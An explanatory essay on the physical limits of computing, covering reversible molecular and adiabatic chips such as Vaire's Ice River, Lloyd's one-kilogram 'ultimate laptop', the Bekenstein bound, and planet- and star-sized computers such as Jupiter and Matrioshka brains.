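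Suppose that each molecule in the ball of molecular computers needs one repair per day and that each repair erases one bit at the Landauer limit. The repairs produce 0.033 watts of heat per cubic metre, so a ball with a radius of 45 kilometres would use its entire cooling capacity to remove that heat. The largest possible radius is about half a metre at one repair per molecule per second, and 16,500 kilometres at one per year. A large reversible computer therefore needs very reliable parts. Disturbances from outside are easier to deal with because they enter through the surface, so they grow no faster than the cooling capacity as the ball gets larger.

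Memory also limits how long a reversible computer can avoid erasure. Each answer it copies needs blank memory. Once the memory is full, the computer must either erase something or undo old work, which also removes the answers from that work. A computer that constantly receives new data from outside would fill its memory especially quickly.

Sharing memory between the molecules is also difficult. Earley considered a pool of memory units floating in the same liquid. As molecules take units out, the remaining ones become harder to collect, and a molecule with very little fuel cannot overcome much resistance. At a bias of 0.01, the molecules could use only about 2 per cent of the simplest kind of pool. More complex schemes make the whole pool available, but each exchange then takes roughly ten times as long as an ordinary step.

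### Synchronising the parts

The parts of a useful computer also have to exchange results, and this becomes very slow in a large reversible machine. Earley compares two communicating parts to wagons on crossing railway tracks. Each wagon opens the other's barrier, so both have to be at the crossing before either can pass. But the wagons roll back and forth at random with only a slight forward bias, so the first to arrive will almost certainly roll away before the other gets there.

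The chance that one wagon is at the crossing is roughly proportional to the bias b, so the chance that both are there at once is proportional to b². At a bias of 0.01, an independent part needs about 100 attempted steps for each net step, while two parts need about 10,000 to synchronise.

An ordinary computer avoids this problem by making the first part wait. But waiting is irreversible, because a stopped part keeps no record of how long it has waited and so could not run backwards correctly. It could count the time and reverse the count after the meeting, but Earley found that this is no faster. The extra delay applies to every kind of reversible computer, including quantum ones, unless the parts' exact meeting time is predictable to them.

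The bias falls in proportion to √(A/V) as the machine grows. In a machine 1,000 times longer on each side, independent steps are 32 times slower and synchronised steps 1,000 times slower. The larger machine has a billion times as many parts, so its total rate of synchronised steps rises a millionfold, the same as for an irreversible computer. If every step needed synchronising, a reversible machine would therefore scale no better than an irreversible one.

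Earley suggests two ways around this. The computer could give more of its energy to the few parts that are synchronising at any moment, which would let them run as fast as independent parts, but the share of parts that could do this at once would fall 32-fold in the larger machine. Alternatively, a quantum computer could perform all its steps one after another and switch between tasks, so that separate parts never have to synchronise.

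*On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (Earley, 2021), the thesis that brought these results together, concludes that interactions undermine the √(AV) rule but that reversible computers can still scale better than irreversible ones. Whether they do depends on how often their parts need to communicate. Checking many possible solutions to a puzzle would suit such a machine well. Neurons exchange signals all the time, so a brain emulation would suit it poorly unless each part simulated a large group of neurons.

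### Energy recovery in real chips

Vaire Computing, a company in London, has made the most advanced attempt to build this kind of hardware. Earley co-founded it in 2021 and is its chief technology officer, and Frank also works there. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator gradually raises the voltage, recovers part of the energy as the voltage falls, and reuses it in the next cycle.

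In an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank told the magazine that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with a power supply of this kind, and that neither saves much energy alone.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times, states that an ordinary power supply that switched abruptly used 1.77 times as much energy as the resonator when driving a set of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much when driving an adding circuit. The resonator therefore saved 44 and 29 per cent, and the second figure agrees with the one in Science News. Simulations had predicted a ratio of 2. The chip handled data at 500 megahertz, a little over a quarter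 of an H100's clock rate.

No independent laboratory appears to have published measurements of the chip. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire expected to halve the energy used by many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified its results. Engineers who commented on the later test for Science News were encouraging, but nothing in the article indicates that they measured the chip themselves. One of them, Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University, noted that the method is slow. Because the chips stay cooler, engineers could pack more of them together to make up for the lost speed, but at a higher cost.

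The test also doesn't show that Ice River could compete with the best ordinary chips. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had focused on the resonator and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized". She said the company would aim for competitive power use, performance and size with a second chip. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described the technology as a promising component that needed further demonstrations.

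Predicted savings are larger for designs that have not been built. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated small circuits, including a two-bit multiplier, using a modern transistor process. The adiabatic versions used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones, but only at lower clock rates. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), a modelled circuit recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would cut the heat thirtyfold.

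An extremely cold device can approach the Landauer limit without recovering energy in this way, but it needs a refrigerator. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory that runs at −269 °C and flips a bit using an estimated five times the minimum energy at that temperature. With a perfect refrigerator, the total energy used, including cooling, would be five times the limit at room temperature. A real refrigerator would use more.

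Vaire aims to eventually build an AI chip nearly 4,000 times more energy efficient than present silicon, according to eeNews Europe. In measurements, its adder improved efficiency by a factor of 1.41. Today's logic gates use between 35,000 and 35 million times the Landauer limit, so even a 4,000-fold improvement would leave them above it. For now, recovering more of the electrical energy in each switch matters far more than avoiding the Landauer limit.

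## One kilogram of matter computing at the limits of physics

Reversible computing can avoid most of the heat from each operation, but quantum mechanics still limits how fast an operation can happen. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out what physics would allow, ignoring engineering problems. He considered an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

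### How energy limits speed

To flip a bit, a computer has to move it into a new state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

t = h ÷ 4E,

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. In quantum mechanics, a state can combine parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by h. Suppose a bit combines equal parts with energies of zero and 2E, so that its average energy is E. Only the second part oscillates, at 2E/h cycles per second, and the bit has flipped once that part completes half a cycle, which takes h/4E seconds. Margolus and Levitin showed that no other combination with the same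 average energy flips faster. Older bounds used the spread of energies instead of the average, so they set no limit for a system with little energy but a very large spread.

Lloyd counted all the energy in the kilogram, including its mass:

E = mc² ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules,

4E ÷ h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

For a long sequence of different states, the limit is half as high. Dividing the energy among more parts does not raise the total speed, because each part then runs more slowly. This limit concerns the energy that must be present during an operation, whereas the Landauer limit concerns the energy lost as heat.

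Present computers are far slower than this because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the switching energy of a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Even that small amount of energy would allow 6 × 10¹⁷ switches a second, over 300 million times the clock rate of an H100. Some small quantum systems already reach the limit for the energy they use. Lloyd's example is an early kind of quantum computer that stores each bit on an atomic nucleus and flips it with a magnetic field.

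Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and concluded that a processor of mass M can handle at most Mc²/h bits a second. For a kilogram this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Bremermann's limit concerns the energy needed to communicate a bit, while Margolus and Levitin's concerns changes of state. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation.

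Bremermann's limit still shows how little brute force can achieve. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) reports Bremermann's example of a processor with the mass of the Earth, which could handle about 10⁷⁵ bits a second. A grid of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns, far too many for that processor to check one by one.

### How much the litre could store

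Entropy limits how much an object can store, because each stored pattern needs a state of its own. To estimate the largest possible entropy, Lloyd imagined turning the whole kilogram into radiation inside the litre. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's centre. Its entropy would be

S = 4E ÷ 3T ≈ 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin,

and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. This counts only photons, the particles of light. Other particles would add little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the total only tenfold.

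The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit. In *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, he recalls imagining an object that someone lowers slowly to the edge of a black hole, using the energy it gives up on the way to do work elsewhere. When the object falls in, its entropy vanishes from view. Total entropy cannot fall, so the hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, must grow by at least as much. The object's energy and size determine how much the hole grows, and therefore how much entropy the object could have had. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the resulting Bekenstein bound as

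S ≤ 2πkRE ÷ ħc,

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E its total energy and ħ is h/2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre ball, this allows 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate for radiation.

| Limit | What it limits | What it depends on | One kilogram in one litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | Bits handled per second | Mass | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Margolus-Levitin | Changes of state per second | Average energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
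| Lloyd's radiation estimate | Bits stored | Energy and volume | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored | Energy and radius | 1.6 × 10⁴² |

Physicists still disagree about what the Bekenstein bound means. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, defended it against several proposed counterexamples, such as a world with very many kinds of very light particles. But Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, say his formula left its terms ambiguous. The widely accepted, proven version concerns how well measurements within a region can distinguish matter from empty space. Hayden and Wang call the broader reading, as a limit on the information that matter can carry, "folklore rather than established fact". In their model, the bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but it held for a weaker kind of quantum information only when they restricted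 the sender as well as the receiver. Lloyd's figure for the litre does not depend on this dispute, because he counted the states of the radiation directly.

### Light is slow inside the litre

At full speed, each bit in the ultimate laptop would flip about once every 3.9 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Light takes 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the one-litre laptop, which is 10 centimetres wide, so each bit would flip 8.5 billion times during the crossing. If one flip seemed to last a millisecond, the time a signal takes to cross a synapse, the crossing would seem to take more than three months.

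In the time a bit takes to flip, light travels 12 picometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. That is roughly three times the average distance between bits, so a bit can affect only its near neighbours before it flips again. The computer therefore has to work in parallel, on tasks whose parts rarely need results from distant parts of the computer.

### Compressing the computer into a black hole

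A smaller computer of the same mass could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and its signals would travel shorter distances. But it would have fewer bits, so each would flip more often. By Lloyd's formula for radiation, the number of times a bit flips while a signal crosses the computer falls only with the fourth root of the computer's width. The second row of the table extends his calculation to a computer one nanometre wide.

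| Width of the kilogram | Bits | Time per flip | Time for a signal to cross | Flips during a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁰ s | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 8.5 billion |
| 1 nanometre | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ s | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ s | 85 million |
| 3 × 10⁻²⁷ m (black hole) | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻³⁵ s | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ s | 0.2 |

The last row shows the smallest possible size, at which the kilogram collapses into a black hole. A signal can then travel around to the far side in less time than the average bit takes to flip. Lloyd calls such a computer fully serial. Its 10¹⁶ bits would still flip at the same time, but each could use results from all the others at every step. Its memory would be about 4,800 terabytes, nearly five times Sharma's estimate for a human brain.

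Gravity also limits the speed of a single chain of steps. Gorelik points out that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. A heavier processor has more energy and could switch faster, but it must also be wider to avoid collapsing, so signals take longer to cross it. The switching and crossing times are equal at a mass of about 55 micrograms, and on this argument no serial processor could exceed about 10⁴³ steps a second. *Information, information processing and gravity* (2007) applies similar reasoning to parallel computers and finds that the highest total rate of computation in a region grows only in proportion to the region's radius.

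A black hole could compute only if information can get out of it. Black holes evaporate by giving off radiation, and Lloyd relied on theories in which this radiation carries a scrambled record of whatever fell in. An operator would encode a program in the matter that forms the hole, then read the answer from the radiation. A one-kilogram hole would last only about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations, and would release as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT.

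Reilly and Lloyd returned to the idea 25 years later and doubted that it could work. The operator could not begin to extract the answer until half of the hole's lifetime had passed, and would then have to measure all the radiation emitted up to that point. Decoding it might be as hard as breaking a cipher. Errors are another obstacle, because a black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to record them. By their formula, a one-kilogram hole must make fewer than about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. They also find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program such a computer.

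### Heat and errors in the ultimate laptop

Lloyd said that even the uncompressed laptop would look like a thermonuclear explosion. If every operation were reversible, it would still have to correct errors by moving the unwanted information out through its surface.

Lloyd assumed that the laptop gets rid of its errors as radiation at its own temperature. The Stefan-Boltzmann law, which also sets the size of a radiator in orbit, then limits a litre-sized cube to about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second. The highest tolerable error rate is

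(7 × 10⁴⁰) ÷ (5.4 × 10⁵⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one error in about 7.5 billion operations. At that rate the laptop would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would give off energy equal to its entire mass in less than a nanosecond, so it would need an equally large supply from outside. Lloyd concluded that the heat from correcting errors "clearly suggests the necessity of operating at a slower speed".

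Nobody knows how to control matter in such a state. Lloyd's closest real example is a collision between two heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator. It lasts about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, long enough for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, or one per bit.

### Objections to treating the limits as achievable speeds

Lloyd warned that computers might never reach these limits. Later work has questioned whether the Margolus-Levitin bound limits computing speed as he assumed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) described a quantum computer that could perform any number of steps in roughly the minimum time the bound allows for flipping a single bit.

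Jordan's computer has a clock that records which step it has reached. The clock can be in a quantum combination of many readings, which forms a wave that moves along the list of steps. If the wave is as wide as the whole program, it overlaps with its earlier positions for most of the journey. The computer then passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is. Idle steps before and after the program let the wave start before the first real step and end mostly after the last. In Jordan's worked example, a final measurement finds the program complete at least 88 per cent of the time.

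The Margolus-Levitin theorem remains correct, because it limits how often a system can reach a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. Jordan showed that a useful computing step need not reach such a state, so energy alone does not limit computing speed. If the forces between bits have a fixed strength, his design needs less energy for a given speed but does not become arbitrarily fast. It is also unknown whether the design could work despite noise. Jordan expects a speed limit to reappear once other physical constraints are included, such as how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them.

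Few systems can reach the Margolus-Levitin bound exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) finds that a system with some chance of being in any of its possible states can never reach it, which rules out anything in ordinary thermal equilibrium. Lloyd avoided this problem by assuming complete control over the laptop's exact state, even though that state would look like random heat from outside. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) adds that the time in such bounds is not always the duration of a real process.

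### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also estimated what a kilogram could do without turning into radiation. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and each could in principle hold one bit. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ in total. Each bit would go through about 330,000 operations while light crossed the litre, so this computer would also be parallel, but much less so than the ultimate laptop. Reading its memory would be slow. At 10¹² bits a second, even a hundredth of it would take about 3,200 years to read one bit after another. (Lloyd gives 10,000 years.)

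Heat would limit this computer long before the Margolus-Levitin bound did. Cooling at 100 watts per square centimetre would remove 60 kilowatts from a litre-sized cube. That would allow the computer to erase 2 × 10²⁵ bits a second at room temperature and the Landauer limit. If it ran at 10⁴⁰ operations a second, it could discard a bit or correct an error only once in about 500 trillion operations. If every operation erased a bit, the computer would produce 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

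Even with that cooling limit, 60 kilowatts at Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule would power nearly two billion minds that each need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each atom stored one bit and each mind needed Sharma's 1,000 terabytes, the kilogram could store about 1.2 billion minds, but no atoms would be left for processing or cooling.

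## Planet-sized and star-powered computers: one mind or many

A kilogram of matter has little surface to cool it, so getting far more computing power would require a much larger machine. A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. A Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian dolls, is a set of computing shells nested around a star. Signals would take from a few hundredths of a second to several months to cross such machines, which raises the question of whether each could be a single mind.

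### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg (1999) sketched three very large computers in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Zeus is a planet of nearly solid, diamond-like carbon, powered by fusion reactors outside its radiation shield. Uranos is a swarm of solar collectors and computers around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Chronos is a ball of matter several hundred times denser than an atomic nucleus, made from the stars of a whole cluster.

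| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg | up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | 5 × 10³⁵ kg |
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km | 100 km |
| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K | 10⁹ K |
| Power | 10 GW | 1.1 × 10²⁶ W | 7 × 10³⁹ W |
| Bits erased per second, at most | 2.6 × 10³² | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Storage, at most | 10⁴⁷ bits | 10⁵² bits | 5 × 10⁶¹ bits |
| Time for light to cross | 0.06 seconds | 17 minutes | 0.0007 seconds |

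(The table corrects some of Sandberg's figures. Uranos uses 30 per cent of its star's output, which is 1.1 × 10²⁶ watts and not 3 × 10²⁵, so it can erase about four times as many bits as he states. A ball with the size and temperature of Chronos would radiate about seven times his 10³⁹ watts.)

Gravity limits the size of a solid planet like Zeus. The pressure at its centre grows with the square of its radius, and above a radius of about 9,760 kilometres that pressure would crush the bonds between the carbon atoms. A structure half as dense could be twice as wide and four times as heavy, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

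Zeus is only one degree warmer than the space around it, so each square kilometre of its surface sheds 10 watts. The whole planet runs on about as much power as five Hoover Dams. Uranos can erase about 10¹⁴ times as many bits per second (Sandberg's printed figure is 10²²). Sandberg suggests using planets like Zeus as archives in orbit outside the swarm, while Uranos does the processing.

Chronos could not exist, because its mass of 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms would become a black hole within a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, and its radius is 7,000 times smaller than that. Sandberg relies on rotation to stop the collapse, but by a rough estimate the surface would have to move thousands of times faster than light. An ordinary neutron star, about 10 kilometres in radius, can support itself, and light crosses it in 67 microseconds, but most of its interior is probably a superfluid, which Sandberg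 considers unsuitable for storing information.

### A thin cortex around a ball of wiring

Sandberg divides the hardware of Zeus into small processing and memory units, which he calls nodes. Each node is 0.3 millimetres wide, so that light can cross it in one picosecond, the time one switch takes. Each has about 100 links, nearly all to its neighbours and on average one to a distant part of the planet. This pattern, known as a small-world network, lets a message get from any node to any other in a few hops.

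The few long links take up nearly all the space. They average 12,000 kilometres, so even a link a tenth of a micrometre wide has a volume of 120 cubic millimetres. Two nodes share each link, so each 0.027-cubic-millimetre node has 60 cubic millimetres of long-distance wiring, about 2,200 times its own volume. In a human brain, by contrast, white matter, which contains the long-distance wiring, takes up less space than grey matter.

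Sandberg therefore puts the nodes in a layer at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and fills the interior with optical links. He chose this layout because it uses the least volume and keeps the nodes, which produce most of the heat, close to the radiators. The layer is about 1,350 metres thick. By his formula, a larger planet would have a layer of the same thickness, because its links would be proportionally longer. The number of nodes would therefore grow with surface area, not volume.

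The longest straight link runs through the centre, and a signal needs

18,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.06 seconds

to travel along it in a vacuum, or 0.09 seconds in glass fibre. An average link takes 0.04 seconds in a vacuum. These delays are similar to those in a human brain, where a spike takes 25 to 120 milliseconds to get from front to back in a typical thin fibre. But a picosecond switch could operate 60 billion times while light crossed the planet. If each switch seemed to last a millisecond, the crossing would seem to take nearly two years.

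Sandberg overestimates how much hardware would fit. The volumes he gives have room for 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, a billion times fewer than the 5 × 10³⁷ he reports. If each node performed one operation per picosecond, the computer would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second instead of his 10⁴⁹, although he notes that a node could contain many processors. His storage figure also looks high. At 10 atoms per bit, which he takes from research on molecular computers, the layer would hold about 10⁴⁶ bits. That is still enough for 10³⁰ human brains, by Sharma's estimate of a brain's memory.

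Links a tenth of a micrometre wide may be impractical too, because visible light has a wavelength several times that width. With links one micrometre wide, the computing layer would be only about 14 metres thick.

Power is an even tighter constraint. On 10 gigawatts, each node could erase about 5,000 bits a second, or one for every 200 million switching operations, so nearly all the computing would have to be reversible. Messages also need energy, for which Sandberg uses a minimum of roughly kT per bit. At 4 kelvin, each of the planet's 2.5 × 10³⁰ links could then carry only about 70 bits a second if the receivers turned all of that energy into heat. Recovering most of it would allow much more traffic.

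### Why a slower machine can be larger

In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg worked out how large a ball of computing hardware can be before it overheats. If the ball produces P watts in every cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface, its greatest radius is

R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P,

where T is the highest temperature it can stand and σ is the constant from the Stefan-Boltzmann law. Sandberg uses 3,600 kelvin, roughly the point at which any molecular material melts. The next table applies the formula at that temperature and at 300 kelvin.

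| Hardware | Heat per cubic metre | Greatest radius at 3,600 K | Greatest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 100 million W | 29 cm | 0.01 mm |
| Brain tissue | 14,300 W | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Quantum dots | 62,000 W | 460 m | 2 cm |
| Quantum dots at 3 per cent of full speed | 62 W | 460 km | 22 m |

A planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could produce only about 5 watts of heat per cubic metre, even if it glowed at 3,600 kelvin. Brain tissue produces 3,000 times as much. Sandberg concludes that a planet-sized computer would have to be reversible or consist mostly of passive storage.

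In the last two rows, running a reversible computer at 3 per cent of full speed cuts its heat per cubic metre a thousandfold, which allows a ball 1,000 times wider. The larger ball does 32 million times as much computing in total, as the √(AV) rule predicts.

The larger machine is also less unified. At 3 per cent of full speed, each step lasts 32 times longer, so a region that works in step can be 32 times wider and contain 32,000 times as much hardware. But the whole machine has a billion times as much hardware, so it contains 32,000 times as many of these regions, and each makes up a much smaller share of the whole.

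Zeus would have to slow down much further. Its computing layer has a volume of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres and would produce nearly 10²³ watts if filled with quantum dots running at full speed. To stay within 10 gigawatts, it would have to run about 3 million times slower, with each switch taking 3 microseconds instead of a picosecond. Light would then cross the planet in 20,000 switching times instead of 60 billion, and a region nearly a kilometre wide could stay synchronised.

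With pumped coolant, the machine could be larger. Sandberg assumes that each square metre of pipe can carry away 100 kilowatts. In a ball with a radius of one kilometre, quantum dots running at full speed would need so much piping that about 0.5 per cent of the volume would be left for computing (the essay gives 0.1 per cent). At 3 per cent of full speed, computing hardware could fill 86 per cent. In very large balls, this share is inversely proportional to the radius, so a planet-sized computer would still be mostly pipes unless it ran very slowly.

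### A Matrioshka brain, shell by shell

In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposed building computers from microscopic parts and arranging them in shells around a star. The innermost shell absorbs the starlight, uses the energy to compute, and releases it as heat from its outer side. The next shell is further out and cooler, so it can run on that heat, and so on outwards until the last shell is hardly warmer than space. Each shell takes in the star's full output and passes on the same amount of energy at a lower temperature.

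Colder shells can do more with the same power but have to be much larger. If a shell uses a power P for erasing bits at temperature T, the Landauer limit allows at most

P ÷ (kT ln 2)

erasures a second, so the number grows as 1/T. The shell must also radiate that power into space, which by the Stefan-Boltzmann law requires a radius of

r = √(P ÷ 4πσ) ÷ T².

Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of operations but makes the shell four times as wide, so signals take four times as long to cross it.

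For the Sun, P is 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, and the formula gives a radius of 2.32 × 10¹⁶ ÷ T² metres. At 4 kelvin, that is about 1.45 × 10¹⁵ metres, more than 300 times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Light needs 56 days to travel one radius and 112 days to cross the shell. Space is at about 2.7 kelvin and warms the shell slightly, so to stay at 4 kelvin a real shell would need a radius about 12 per cent larger, or 63 light-days.

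Nesting shells does not increase the total number of erasures beyond what one perfect outer shell could do. A shell at temperature T₂ that runs on heat from a shell at T₁ can at best turn a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of it into work, which allows

(P ÷ k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

erasures a second. When the shells are added together, all the intermediate temperatures cancel and only those of the star and the outermost shell remain. The table gives an example with six shells around the Sun, assuming perfect engines and ignoring heat radiated back inwards. The last column shows how much material each shell would have per square metre if it received everything in the planets except hydrogen and helium, which Sandberg puts at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms.

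| Temperature | Radius | Light crosses one radius in | Bits erased per second | Material per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 23 million km | 77 seconds | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 25 tonnes |
| 400 K | 145 million km | 8 minutes | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 640 kg |
| 100 K | 2.3 billion km | 2 hours | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.5 kg |
| 40 K | 14 billion km | 13 hours | 6 × 10⁴⁷ | 64 g |
| 10 K | 230 billion km | 9 days | 3 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.25 g |
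| 4 K | 1,450 billion km | 56 days | 6 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.006 g |

The outermost shell does 60 per cent of the erasing, and the three innermost together do 4 per cent. But the planets don't contain enough material to build the outermost shell. All their material, spread over the shell, would be equivalent to a film of diamond about two nanometres thick.

A builder with limited material would prefer a small, hot swarm. A panel of fixed area at temperature T radiates power in proportion to T⁴, and each erasure takes energy in proportion to T, so the panel can erase bits at a rate proportional to T³. A square metre at 400 kelvin can erase a million times as many bits per second as one at 4 kelvin. The astronomer Jason Wright reached the same conclusion about computing per kilogram, and considers very cold swarms unlikely because they use material so inefficiently.

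Sandberg calculated an optimum of 6 kelvin for a single shell, with a radius of 26 light-days. He assumed that the shell first turns sunlight into heat at its own temperature, so that little useful energy remains once it is nearly as cold as space. Solar cells avoid this loss by making electricity directly from the light, in which case a colder shell would always do slightly more. Either way, he considered such a shell far too large because of the material and the delays. (His figure of 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second is about 35 times what his formula gives.)

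A Matrioshka brain would consist of separate orbiting machines, because a rigid shell would be unstable. The machines would have to steer constantly, or collisions could begin to destroy the swarm within a few orbits.

### One intelligence or a federation

In June 2025, about 25 astronomers, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss computing swarms of this kind. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports their conclusions. The participants mainly considered swarms around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, where infalling gas can shine far more brightly than any star. They wanted to know what such a swarm would look like through a telescope, which depends partly on whether it acts as one mind.

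They thought delay might matter more than power in deciding this. Signals take about 10 minutes to travel around a swarm at a Sun-like star, but days to years at a giant black hole. A brighter source makes the delay longer, because the machines must be further away to stay cool. Around a black hole of a million solar masses that is swallowing gas as fast as it can, computers at 300 kelvin would have to be about a parsec (3.3 light-years) away. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is so dim that the computers could be within about 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or 14 light-hours.

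At a distance of one parsec, it may be better to send large amounts of data on physical storage devices than by radio. The workshop's example is a swarm around a black hole of 10 million solar masses, where one orbit takes about 30,000 years. A radio link carrying a few gigabits a second would take about that long to send a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), so a courier drifting along its orbit with that much data could deliver it just as quickly. Urgent messages would still go by radio or laser. With a faster link, couriers would be worthwhile only for larger amounts of data.

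Curtis and colleagues expect a large swarm to think at several speeds. Each machine would do as much as possible with nearby data and exchange results with distant machines only when necessary. Fast controllers would regulate the collectors and radiators, a few coordinators would manage each ring of machines, and a much slower level would combine results from the whole swarm. Over time, the slow level could set goals for the fast ones.

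They describe two outcomes. A coherent swarm would remain one mind, and some participants saw no limit to its size as long as its organisation adapted to the delays. But building it would take tens of thousands of years, and its purpose would have to stay the same throughout. An incoherent swarm would be more like an ecosystem, with many minds of different sizes that cooperated or competed. Some ways of coping with delay make this second outcome more likely. For example, dividing the work among specialists that rarely communicate makes it harder to keep the swarm a single mind.

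The workshop participants did not settle which outcome is more likely. Their arguments about delay follow from physics, but their views on how such minds would behave are speculation, since nobody has built or observed one. They proposed a simulator that would model computing, power, cooling and delay together to test such designs.

### Does physics rule out a Jupiter brain?

Jacob Cannell, who argued that the human brain is close to the limits of efficiency, also claims that physics rules out Jupiter brains. Signal delays support his claim if a Jupiter brain has to think as one unit at the speed of its switches. With picosecond switches, no region wider than 0.3 millimetres can work as one unit at that speed.

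Sandberg thinks a mind does not need to work this way, because the human brain doesn't. The brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, but people can react faster because lower-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own. People also tend to believe they consciously decided on an action, even when those systems began it several hundred milliseconds before the person was aware of it. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels, each slower than the one below, and still experience itself as one.

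In a planet like Zeus, a region 30 centimetres wide could complete a shared step a billion times a second. A region 300 metres wide could do so a million times a second, one 300 kilometres wide a thousand times, and the whole planet about 16 times. That is faster than a human brain acts as a whole, so physics allows a planet-sized mind that thinks as a whole at human speed while its parts think up to a billion times faster.

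Star-sized machines would be much slower at thinking that involves the whole machine. If each second of human-like thought required signals to cross the machine about ten times, that much thought would take nearly three hours in Uranos and three years in the 4-kelvin shell. A reply that needed only nearby hardware could still be immediate.

Cannell's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about physics, although he is right that such a machine could not be a scaled-up version of a fast, tightly connected mind. Whether its levels would form one mind or only a well-organised group depends on how much a mind's parts have to share, which physics does not determine. Sandberg's evidence from human brains covers delays of a fraction of a second, so it only weakly supports the possibility of a mind with delays of months between its parts.

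### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that alien civilisations are invisible because they lie dormant until the universe cools. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's dormancy in hot weather.

Radiation left over from the early universe fills space and is now at about 3 kelvin. It cools exponentially as space expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will be colder than the radiation that an expanding universe always produces, which sets a final temperature of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, the energy in the Earth's mass would then allow more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now.

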